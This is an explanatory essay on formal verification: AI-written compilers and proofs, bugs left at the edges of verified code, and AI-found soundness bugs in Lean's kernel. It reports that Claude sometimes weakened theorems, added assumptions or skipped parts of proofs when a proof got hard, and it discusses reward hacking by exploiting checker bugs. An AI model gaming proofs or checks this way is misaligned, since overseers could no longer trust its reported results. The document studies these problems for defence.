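The AI-written C compiler that de Moura cites, from February 2026, has no proof of correctness. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Towards the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke something that had worked before.

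Chris Lattner, who started LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones found that the compiler handled correct programs well but was very poor at detecting errors in incorrect ones. At least one optimisation in the compiler's code had no effect in his tests. Neither a good review nor a 99% pass rate rules out silent errors like those Csmith found in much older compilers.

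AI has also become much better at proving theorems about compilers. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) cites a specialised system that proved 19.4% of 501 theorems from CompCert in 2020, and another that proved 48.3% of a smaller selection in 2024. In February 2026, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) described how Claude wrote a full correctness proof for one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language, by following the method of an earlier human proof. Claude's proof was 7,800 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

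By May, Claude had written a whole verified compiler, Axon, under the supervision of Martin Rinard of MIT. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the work took 34 days. Axon compiles a small language with numbers, arrays and loops but no user-defined functions. One of its theorems is that it accepts every well-formed program, so it can't avoid errors simply by rejecting everything.

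Rinard didn't read the verified code or the proofs. Out of 38,000 lines in total, that left about 200 lines of rules for the source language, 500 for the processor, and some 1,200 lines for the unverified parser and printer. He scanned these and found them broadly plausible, but didn't audit them rigorously.

A test found that Axon was storing values in a register that Apple's operating system reserves. The proof could easily have missed this bug because the formal model described only the processor. The model is also slightly wrong about one multiply-and-add instruction, rounding the result twice when the processor rounds it once.

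Rinard also had to check the theorems, because Lean would accept a proof of a weaker theorem than the one he intended. When a proof became difficult, Claude sometimes weakened the conclusion, added assumptions or left out part of the proof.

The largest such project so far is a Lean copy of CompCert's verified core, which Wang and colleagues completed in about six weeks. One expert directed OpenAI models working in parallel, and only 3 of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.

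| Project | Who wrote the proof | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, first version | People | 42,000 lines of Rocq, including the compiler | 3 person-years |
| seL4, 2009 | People | 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C | 20 person-years for the proof |
| Axon | Claude | 38,000 lines of Lean, including the compiler | 34 days |
| CompCert4Lean | OpenAI models | 392,000 lines of Lean, including the compiler | About six weeks |

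The comparison slightly overstates what the AI systems achieved, because Axon's language is much simpler than C and the OpenAI models had CompCert's finished proofs to work from. But the drop in human effort is too large for these advantages to explain all of it.

The agents translated CompCert's definitions and theorem statements before beginning most of the proofs. Between these two stages, other agents compared the translation with the original and found that 1,091 statements had turned into `True`, which has a trivial proof. Lean had reported no errors. In a later mistake, a theorem about floating-point numbers lost two of its assumptions, which made it false. The agents discovered this when they found a counterexample while working on the proof. Trying to prove a statement can reveal that it is too strong, but is little help in detecting one that is too weak, because weakening a statement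 makes it easier to prove.

No theorem shows that the Lean version matches the original, so the evidence for this comes from the agents' audits and from tests. For example, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs compared at one optimisation level. A translation error in an intermediate language wouldn't invalidate the final theorem, which is only about C and assembly. But an error in the rules for C could mean that the theorem is true of a language that differs from C, so a human reviewer should start with those rules.

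*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes an AI system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from the existing proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel. People had already chosen the specification and worked out which theorems the proof needed, which was a large part of the work of verifying seL4.

### Why the source program still matters

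If someone proves that a C program meets its specification, CompCert's theorem extends that result to the compiled program, so nobody has to read the machine code or verify it separately. One theorem covers every program CompCert compiles, so it's worth having experts carefully check the rules for C, which took 1,100 lines in Leroy's version.

But CompCert takes the C program as its specification, so it can work correctly and still produce machine code that does the wrong thing. Suppose the clinic asks an AI to rewrite its sorting program in C, and the AI writes `<` where it should have written `<=`. The compiled program will put Chloe ahead of Ana, who arrived first. If the AI also adds a line that drops every patient without a phone number, the compiled program will drop them too.

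If the clinic runs the sorting program on a properly configured seL4 system, the program can't alter the billing records, even if the AI wrote it to do so. But seL4's proof doesn't show that the waiting list is in the right order.

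## Where do errors remain in software that has been proved correct?

Csmith's random programs exposed bugs in CompCert only in the parts its proof did not cover. Researchers have since searched other verified software and found faults in the unverified code next to the verified part, in the tools and runtime that the guarantee depends on, and in the specifications and proofs. One of the largest searches took one weekend because an AI did most of the work.

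### 105 million runs of lean-zip

The library lean-zip compresses and decompresses files in the same formats as zlib, a widely used C library. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, built it with Anthropic's Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026, according to CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*. AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs.

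The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte with lean-zip, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data. A later version replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described the result in March as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input", which is fair apart from the size limit.

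*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how, in April, the researcher Kiran Gopinathan set a Claude agent to attack the library. Gopinathan first removed all the theorems, specifications and documentation, because the agent might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent then tested the library on huge numbers of malformed files, a method called fuzzing, using versions of the program that report memory misuse. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 executions, and added 48 handmade files modelled on past attacks on zlib.

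It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that opens ZIP archives. That code relied on the size stated in a file without comparing it with the real size, so a false size could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to reserve memory. When a program requested an extremely large amount of memory, the runtime's arithmetic overflowed, so it reserved far too little and the program could then write past the end. This bug affected every version of Lean at the time, and attackers can sometimes use this kind of fault to take over a program. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.

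How much credit the proof deserves for the good result is debatable. The main theorem is about files that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas most of the fuzzing, like most attacks, used files from elsewhere. Lean also normally stops a program from reading outside an array, whether or not anyone has proved the program correct, and Claude, in its own assessment, gave much of the credit to Lean's type system. But a fuzzer that looks for crashes won't detect when a program returns the wrong data without crashing, so users have to rely on the theorem to guard against that.

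### The code next to the proof

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months searching, mostly by hand, for errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The protocols that keep these copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement because messages can get lost and servers can crash at any time. The developers of all three systems had machine-checked proofs that they had implemented the protocols correctly.

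The researchers read the code, ran it on a deliberately unreliable network and disk, and found 16 bugs. None was a protocol bug, although they had looked specifically for those. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems, with at least one in each system. The unverified systems are bigger and have far more users to report bugs, so the totals aren't comparable, but finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after eight months of looking is good evidence that the proofs worked.

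Eleven of the 16 bugs were in what the paper calls the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Nine of them made servers crash or hang. Chapar's algorithms assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its shim sent messages in a way that could lose or repeat them. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another Verdi bug was a borderline case, since the function that ran out of stack memory came from verified code, but nobody had proved a limit on how much it would use.

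The code at these interfaces was typically a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the systems relied on. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer at the auditing firm Symbolic Software, found a similar concentration in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries developed by Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. In one, the code put bytes in the wrong order on some processors, which caused real decryption failures in the part of the Signal messenger's protocol meant to resist quantum computers. In another, a message counter could wrap round to zero, so the library would encrypt two messages with a number it must use only once. A third was a missing check on keys received from other people.

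None of these errors contradicts a theorem. The arithmetic inside a cipher can be correct while the code that calls it reuses a number that is supposed to be unique. An overseer who assumes the messages are safe because the cipher is verified has misunderstood what the proof covers.

### The tools underneath

The trusted computing base includes the verifier, the compiler and the runtime, which most developers get from someone else. The overflow in Lean's runtime was a fault in this base. Fonseca and colleagues found three more, two of which could make a failed verification look like a success.

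IronFleet's build tool could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false, and then produce the finished program. The tool ran a verifier, which in turn ran a separate program to search for proofs. If that program crashed, the verifier printed a warning, but the build tool had already stopped reading the verifier's output. The researchers noticed because mismatched libraries kept IronFleet's copy of the proof-searching program from starting at all. In a second case, a user who interrupted the verifier got a message that there were no errors. Both faults were in the software around the verifier's reasoning, where people are less likely to look.

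Some proofs also depend on a translator. To prove something about a Rust program, Cryspen first uses a tool called Hax to translate it into F*, the language of a proof assistant. The translation has 35 phases. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) tested Hax by writing five insecure examples of cryptographic code. All five passed their functional tests, and Hax translated them without a warning. In some, the F* version behaved differently from the Rust, so a proof about the F* version wouldn't apply to the Rust. Elsewhere, the translation was faithful but couldn't represent the property that mattered. Kobeissi planted these flaws, so they show what Hax could miss but aren't evidence that real libraries contain such flaws.

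*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes AI systems that prove theorems about cryptographic code from real products, after Hax or a similar tool has translated it from Rust into Lean. The theorems are about the Lean translation, so a better prover wouldn't help if the translation is wrong.

### Mistakes in the specification or the proof

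Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that its servers no longer filtered out repeated requests. The program still passed verification, because the specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and didn't consider it a bug, since their definition of correctness didn't include that requirement. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whoever is right about the definition, a bank that ran the changed program, assuming each request would take effect only once, could have charged a customer twice for one transfer.

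Kobeissi's other four vulnerabilities were also in specifications and proofs, and they led to a public argument. Cryspen had advertised libcrux as verified and therefore "safe to use and free of bugs", a claim Bernstein (2025) quoted in *Fast, constant-time, correct* before the argument began. After Kobeissi published the first findings in February 2026, Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied with a much more modest claim. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) explains that proofs can rule out whole classes of bugs in large parts of a library, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. The library can still contain bugs, and users still have to trust F*, the compilers and any unverified code.

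He supports this with the record of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux both use. Its 245,000 lines of F* generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and another 1,800 lines of C are unverified. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Bugs were more common in the unverified C, even though it makes up only about 1% of the code that runs.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) described three. They concern ML-KEM, a US standard that lets two computers agree on a secret key and should resist attacks by quantum computers.

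The simplest bug is a rounding error. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, you add half of N before dividing. ML-KEM's compression step divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. The specification of the decompression step also adds 1,664, even though that step divides by a power of two. When the divisor is 2, decompressing 0 should give 0, but under the specification it gives 832. With a divisor of 2,048, 0 still gives 0, so the post slightly overstates the problem when it claims that the specification is wrong for every input. The second bug is a missing conversion in the specification of encryption. Both of these errors are in the specification, and the Rust program is correct. The third bug is a lemma stating that certain numbers all fit in a single bit, when they actually range from 0 to 4,095.

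F* never checked these proofs. It should have rejected them, since a correct program doesn't match an incorrect specification and the lemma is false. The project's build settings made F* accept the relevant modules without proof, and Kobeissi found no automated process that turned on the full checks. The project's status table listed the modules as verified, and Bhargavan replied that every change had to pass verification before it was accepted.

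Bhargavan's claim holds in a narrow sense, because none of the three bugs makes the program itself misbehave. But where those bugs occurred, users could rely only on the programmers' skill and the tests, as with any other library. Kobeissi's firm sells audits, and Cryspen had blocked its account, so neither side was neutral. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and VulnCheck's vulnerability record *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (August 2026) lists several of the faults in unverified code as real and fixed.

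A flaw in a specification does more damage when the program has the same flaw. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) re-examined a program for zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Dittmer, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting the Performance of High-Assurance Cryptography*, had verified the program in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. The program was supposed to guarantee that a cheater couldn't convince the other party of a false statement and that the other party would learn nothing about the secret.

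Both guarantees failed. The proof of the first rested on a flawed model, and an attacker could get an honest user to accept a false statement. The definition behind the second was too weak to stop the other party from recovering the secret. Pereira was partly correcting his own work, since he had also worked on the original program.

Fonseca and colleagues have a good explanation for why verified components usually do so well. A bug in the code gets through only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it. In libcrux, the code was correct and the specification was wrong, so running the proofs would have exposed the mismatch. In the zero-knowledge case, the developers had generated the program from the EasyCrypt model, so no mismatch was possible. An AI that writes both a program and its specification from the same misreading of a request could make the same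 error in both, and the proofs wouldn't reveal it, so a second person, or at least a different AI, should write or check the specification.

| Software | Who searched | Code next to the proof | Tools and runtime | Specifications and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Gopinathan | 1 | 1 | – |
| Three distributed systems | Fonseca and colleagues | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | Kobeissi | 9 | – | 4 |
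| Zero-knowledge program | Oechsner and colleagues | – | – | 2 |

A dash means that the search reported no errors of that kind, though some may exist. Gopinathan had removed lean-zip's specifications, so the test couldn't have found a fault in them. The numbers in the last column are probably too low in general, because a missing requirement is harder to notice than a crash.

### Making the boundary visible

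Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure at the boundary in both. The projects differed in how they managed these failures: whether they documented the boundary systematically, ran the proofs automatically, and stated clearly what the proofs covered.

Amazon's slides on its routines for two common cryptographic operations state clearly what was proved and what was assumed. According to AWS (2024), the proofs show that the exact bytes of machine code, on either of two types of processor, compute the result that a mathematical specification gives. The slides list the main assumptions, which are that the model of the processor matches real ones, that the specification is correct, and that the proof assistant works. Someone who couldn't follow the proofs could still see from this that they don't cover the software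 that calls the routines.

A statement of what has been proved needs to be specific because "verified" can mean several things even within one company. For Amazon's version of ML-KEM, *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, by Kostic, Becker and colleagues, reports proofs that the assembly code computes the right results, but for the C code it reports proofs only that the code doesn't misuse memory or let numbers overflow. For some other algorithms, *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* reports proofs for fixed input sizes, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. These proofs are much stronger than tests because they cover all data of those sizes, but they are weaker than a proof for every size.

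Documentation can also be wrong, as libcrux's status table was. It would be safer for the build system to generate such a table from the proofs it has just checked and mark everything else as unproved. In Lean, the comparator tool already rejects skipped proofs. Proofs also have to be checked again after every change, since a theorem about the old code may not hold for the new version.

The boundary needs testing as well as describing. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only what surrounds the verified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. It runs the shim layer on an unreliable network and disk, and it gives the verifier programs that ought to fail, to check that they do. It also breaks the verified program on purpose. If the verifier accepts the broken version, the specification may be missing something. This last method can be slow. To rediscover the problem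 with repeated requests in IronFleet, the toolkit needed an average of 18 random attempts in one function and 8,015 in another, even after a person had specified where to look.

In the slides for *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, a talk at the 2025 OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan tells users that they mostly don't have to read or understand the proofs. That seems right, but they do have to know what has been proved. If a supplier tells the clinic that its waiting-list software is formally verified, the manager should ask which functions the theorems cover, what they assume about everything else, and whether the checker accepted every proof for the version on the clinic's computers. The clinic can then spend its testing budget on whatever the theorems leave out.

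## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

A clinic that buys verified software relies on the checker that accepted the proofs, and the checker is a program that can have bugs too. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement. AI systems found several of these in Lean in 2026, and one of them produced a fake solution to a famous problem.

### One false proof is enough

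In most software a bug affects one feature. In a kernel, a single soundness bug can make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof, and it correctly accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

The theorem turns a proof `h` of `False` into a proof of any statement P. This is harmless as long as nobody can supply `h`. If a bug lets someone supply it, they could prove that a program that always returns an empty list sorts correctly, and they could also prove that it doesn't.

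A soundness bug doesn't make earlier theorems false. A proof that `sortByKey` is correct is still valid if it doesn't rely on the bug, and once the developers have repaired the kernel, anyone can confirm this by rechecking the proof.

The logic that a proof checker implements could also be at fault. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that logic failed in this way in 1901, when Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. Lean is based on type theory, one of the remedies, which treats an attempt to define such a set as a syntax error. The Lean bugs of 2026 were programming mistakes, not new paradoxes.

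### What a green tick can hide

Many false proofs don't need a soundness bug. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tests seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one describes 1 as prime, and one isn't misleading. Of the six misleading files, three rely on misleading definitions, which only a reader can catch, and three give a false impression of what the kernel has accepted.

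An author can get Lean to accept a theorem without fully proving it by writing `sorry` where a proof should be, or by declaring a false statement such as "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom and then citing it. The command `#print axioms` lists every assumption a theorem depends on, even indirectly. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, so a placeholder or an invented axiom is easy to spot in the list.

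The third file skips the kernel. Lean normally sends each theorem to the kernel during a build, but code inside a file can add a theorem without this step, and the build still succeeds. Replaying the finished build catches this because it sends every theorem to the kernel. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) listed the proof's axioms and replayed all 175,187 of its modules.

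A hostile file could interfere with these checks, so it's safer to run them from outside, with a tool such as comparator or SafeVerify.

Listing a proof's axioms won't expose a soundness bug in the kernel, because a false proof that relies on the bug needs no extra axiom. Replaying the proof won't expose it either, because the faulty kernel will accept the proof again. The routine check is to run the proof through a second kernel that somebody else wrote.

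Faults in the surrounding software can also make a proof checker mark a bad proof as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security firm found the fault while trying out an AI code-review tool. It was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel's logic, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

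### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The procedure halves the number if it's even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, written in Rust by Chris Bailey. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), Kumar used the stunt to help launch his company, which relies on a rival checker that he co-wrote. Claude and anyone else who reviewed the proof could see that it was a cheat.

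On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier found the overflow in Lean's runtime, reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

When someone defines a new type, the kernel has to check that every part of the definition makes sense. But it rewrote one complicated kind of definition in a simpler form first, and never type-checked any part that disappeared in the rewriting. Ordinary Lean code couldn't exploit this, because the software that translates it into the core language does its own check. Kumar's file bypassed that check with code that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

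Some people suggested removing that ability. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject a bad definition regardless of how it was introduced.

Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but the old version had an unrelated bug in how it handled another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a fix was already available. Kumar's proof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and used it in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that AI models had become good enough to find such bugs.

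Two other safeguards also failed. Mario Carneiro's checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because he had copied that part of the kernel's design. According to Lean's notice about the bug, comparator didn't stop it either, and people who check untrusted proofs should update nanoda as well as Lean.

### More bugs, found with AI

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for mistakes with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found more, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them.

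In September, the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 described three more ways to prove `False`, which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. One involved a shortcut in the kernel, which stored the expressions it had found to be equal to save time. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal. But the kernel's test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so its results came to depend on which comparisons it had already made. An OpenAI agent used this to build two false proofs, and nanoda rejected both.

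The second bug was in a test of whether an expression was a logical statement. In some cases the kernel returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression altogether, and so skipped a safeguard. Nanoda also accepted this false proof.

The third bug was in Lean's runtime, which counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make that count overflow, and the kernel would then keep using memory it had already released. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so the bug didn't affect it.

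All three needed a deliberately constructed input, so they are a concern mainly for people who accept proofs from an AI instead of writing their own. The same release also stopped Lean from using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in GMP could make Lean accept false results.

Breitner writes that the wave of AI bug-finding in Lean also reached other proof assistants. Rocq already had a record of soundness bugs, and its developers keep a public list of the critical ones.

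### Do independent checkers help?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case within days in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. To allow independent checking, Lean stores a complete proof term for every theorem, which uses a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

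Isabelle doesn't need to store proofs, because only its few trusted functions can create a theorem. Paulson also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle starts from a small logic and derives recursive functions and complicated data types from it. This is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation can't introduce a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step. Lean's kernel handles such types itself, and the Collatz bug was in that code.

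De Moura answers that independent checking still works, because the fake proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. He also says that nanoda caught the further bugs OpenAI found in the summer.

Paulson's historical claim may well have been right when he made it. Even the later successes came from people who looked for bugs and then tried them on nanoda. Nobody had submitted a false theorem that nanoda exposed. But this matters little to anyone deciding whether to run a second checker, since nanoda would have rejected those proofs whoever sent them. The September bug that nanoda shared with Lean's kernel is a more serious problem for de Moura, because a single mistake was enough to get past both checkers.

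Lean's history supports Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel. Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history. Lean 4's kernel added features for speed, including the type definitions involved in the Collatz case, and these introduced some soundness bugs. Lean's developers are now trying to simplify the kernel.

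### A checker with its own proof

Carneiro describes three ways to guard against bugs in a proof assistant: testing it, writing a second implementation, and proving the implementation correct. Testing is good at finding frequent mistakes, but soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer didn't think of. A proof has to cover those cases too. Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean, which had already exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel, but the proof didn't yet cover the type definitions behind the Collatz bug.

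Looking for a faster route, Breitner asked Claude on 30 July for a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it went along. This was too slow, and he abandoned it after a few weeks. But the work produced a tool that constructs Lean's complicated types from five basic ones, and this tool later caught both false proofs that relied on the kernel's stored comparisons.

Breitner's next attempt was con-leche, a checker written in Lean that comes with a proof of its own consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

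The proof interprets Lean's expressions in set theory. Each type stands for a set, and a value of that type stands for a member of the set. `False` stands for the empty set. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts fits this interpretation. So con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would have to stand for a member of the empty set, which has no members.

A checker that rejected every proof would also satisfy the theorem, but con-leche is useful in practice. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

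The result rests on several things that the proof doesn't establish:

- **Set theory.** The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is free of contradictions. It has to assume something of this kind, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give the required strength: Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is, with the added assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals. These are infinities too large for the standard axioms to prove that they exist. Set theorists have worked with them for decades without finding a contradiction.
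- **The official kernel.** It checked con-leche's proof, so a soundness bug there could in principle have let a bad proof through.
- **The compiler and runtime.** The proof is about con-leche's code in Lean, and a fault in the software that runs this code could still produce a wrong answer.

To guard against faults in the compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so the same low-level fault is unlikely to affect both. Anyone who relies on con-ron's proof also has to trust Aeneas to represent the Rust code faithfully.

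Since October, Lean has come with four additional proof checkers: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all four and the official kernel. De Moura expected the proof for lean4lean to be complete within months. In December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

### Who checks the checker?

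Claude wrote con-leche, which people now use to check proofs that Claude wrote. They don't have to take Claude's word for con-leche, because the official kernel, which people wrote, checked the proof that con-leche is correct.

With con-leche, the official kernel has to be right about one proof instead of every proof that anyone submits. Thousands of AI-written proofs may arrive from strangers, and any of them might exploit a bug. The one proof that the kernel has to get right is con-leche's consistency proof, a single public file that experts can take their time examining and run through nanoda and other checkers. If the consistency proof is valid, a proof that exploits a mistake in the official kernel's logic won't get past con-leche.

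Somebody also has to read the statement of con-leche's theorem. The informal version is short, but the formal one depends on definitions of what con-leche accepts and of the set-theoretic interpretation. If Claude had made a mistake in those definitions, Lean could have accepted a proof of something weaker than consistency. Breitner's supervision is the main protection against this, and other people can also check the statement and definitions without reading the proof. They may have to repeat the check, because the developers are revising Lean's logic and patching con-leche's proof to match.

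Using several checkers reduces the remaining risk, but by less than their number suggests, because they aren't all independent. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs each checker on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Of the 36 checkers that Breitner counted there, con-ron is a translation of con-leche, and lean4lean follows the official kernel closely. If the same AI model writes several checkers, it may also repeat a misunderstanding in each.

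Adding a second checker protects less against an attacker than against random errors. If two checkers each wrongly accept one in a million invalid proofs, independently and at random, both should accept the same one only once in a trillion. But an attacker who can study the code of every checker will look for a proof that passes all of them, and AI makes that search easier. Kumar's proof deliberately combined two unrelated bugs, only one of which anyone had reported. A checker with a valid consistency proof is a better defence, since its logic has no mistake that an attacker could combine with bugs in other checkers.

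So the regress stops at a theorem that people can read and a proof that very different programs have checked. This does not provide certainty, and it still relies on set theory and ordinary hardware, as most mathematicians already do.

### Would an AI cheat without being asked?

AI systems sometimes find a way to earn a reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. An AI that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof could learn to exploit the kernel. On Xena, Kevin Buzzard writes that he thinks Lean's verdict is informative once someone has done the proper tests. Some people think a paper with Lean code must be correct, and others think soundness bugs and reward hacking make Lean's verdict nearly worthless, but Buzzard considers both views too simple.

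Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He considered the apparent exceptions publicity stunts. He has followed the kernel bugs closely, so his account is good evidence that such cheating isn't common in public work. But it doesn't show what happens while companies train their models, or rule out a well-hidden exploit that has gone unnoticed.

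*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* raises the possibility that some of the bugs OpenAI reported turned up during reward hacking, since it's unclear whether OpenAI found them all deliberately. Its two authors, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on a related question. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to become known.

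Max expects training to produce models that cheat, and thinks people will miss some of their tricks. Thomas, who writes and reviews the kind of Lean code that such tricks need, also expects AI to cheat but thinks experts will notice quickly. Comparator exports a finished proof as plain data, so experts can inspect it without running the AI's code. Most exploits also need unusual commands that are easy to search for. For example, when someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

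Thomas's argument is convincing for short proofs. He is more worried about a small exploit inside a huge proof, since AI can now easily write 100 million lines. Extra checkers are most valuable for proofs of that size, but also hardest to run on them. De Moura reports that one project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external checkers won't scale that far. His team is working on a more compact format and on checking only what has changed since the last run.

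## How do we know that the statement proved is the one we meant?

Five checkers can all accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A checker compares a proof with a formal statement, but it can't compare that statement with what the clinic's manager wants from her waiting list, because her wishes aren't stated formally. She could write them down in Lean, and a machine could then try to prove that her version is equivalent to `CorrectSort`. But her version would be another specification, and somebody would still have to judge whether it captured what she wanted, which she may not know herself until someone asks her about details such as ties.

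A mistranslated statement can still be true. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of an AI that has to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean and writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong one.

### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026, on Xena, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask when somebody claims to have checked a theorem in Lean, especially if an AI wrote the code:

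1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem in ordinary mathematical language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four questions for Alpöge's proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. For the third, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. For the fourth, several checkers accepted the proof.

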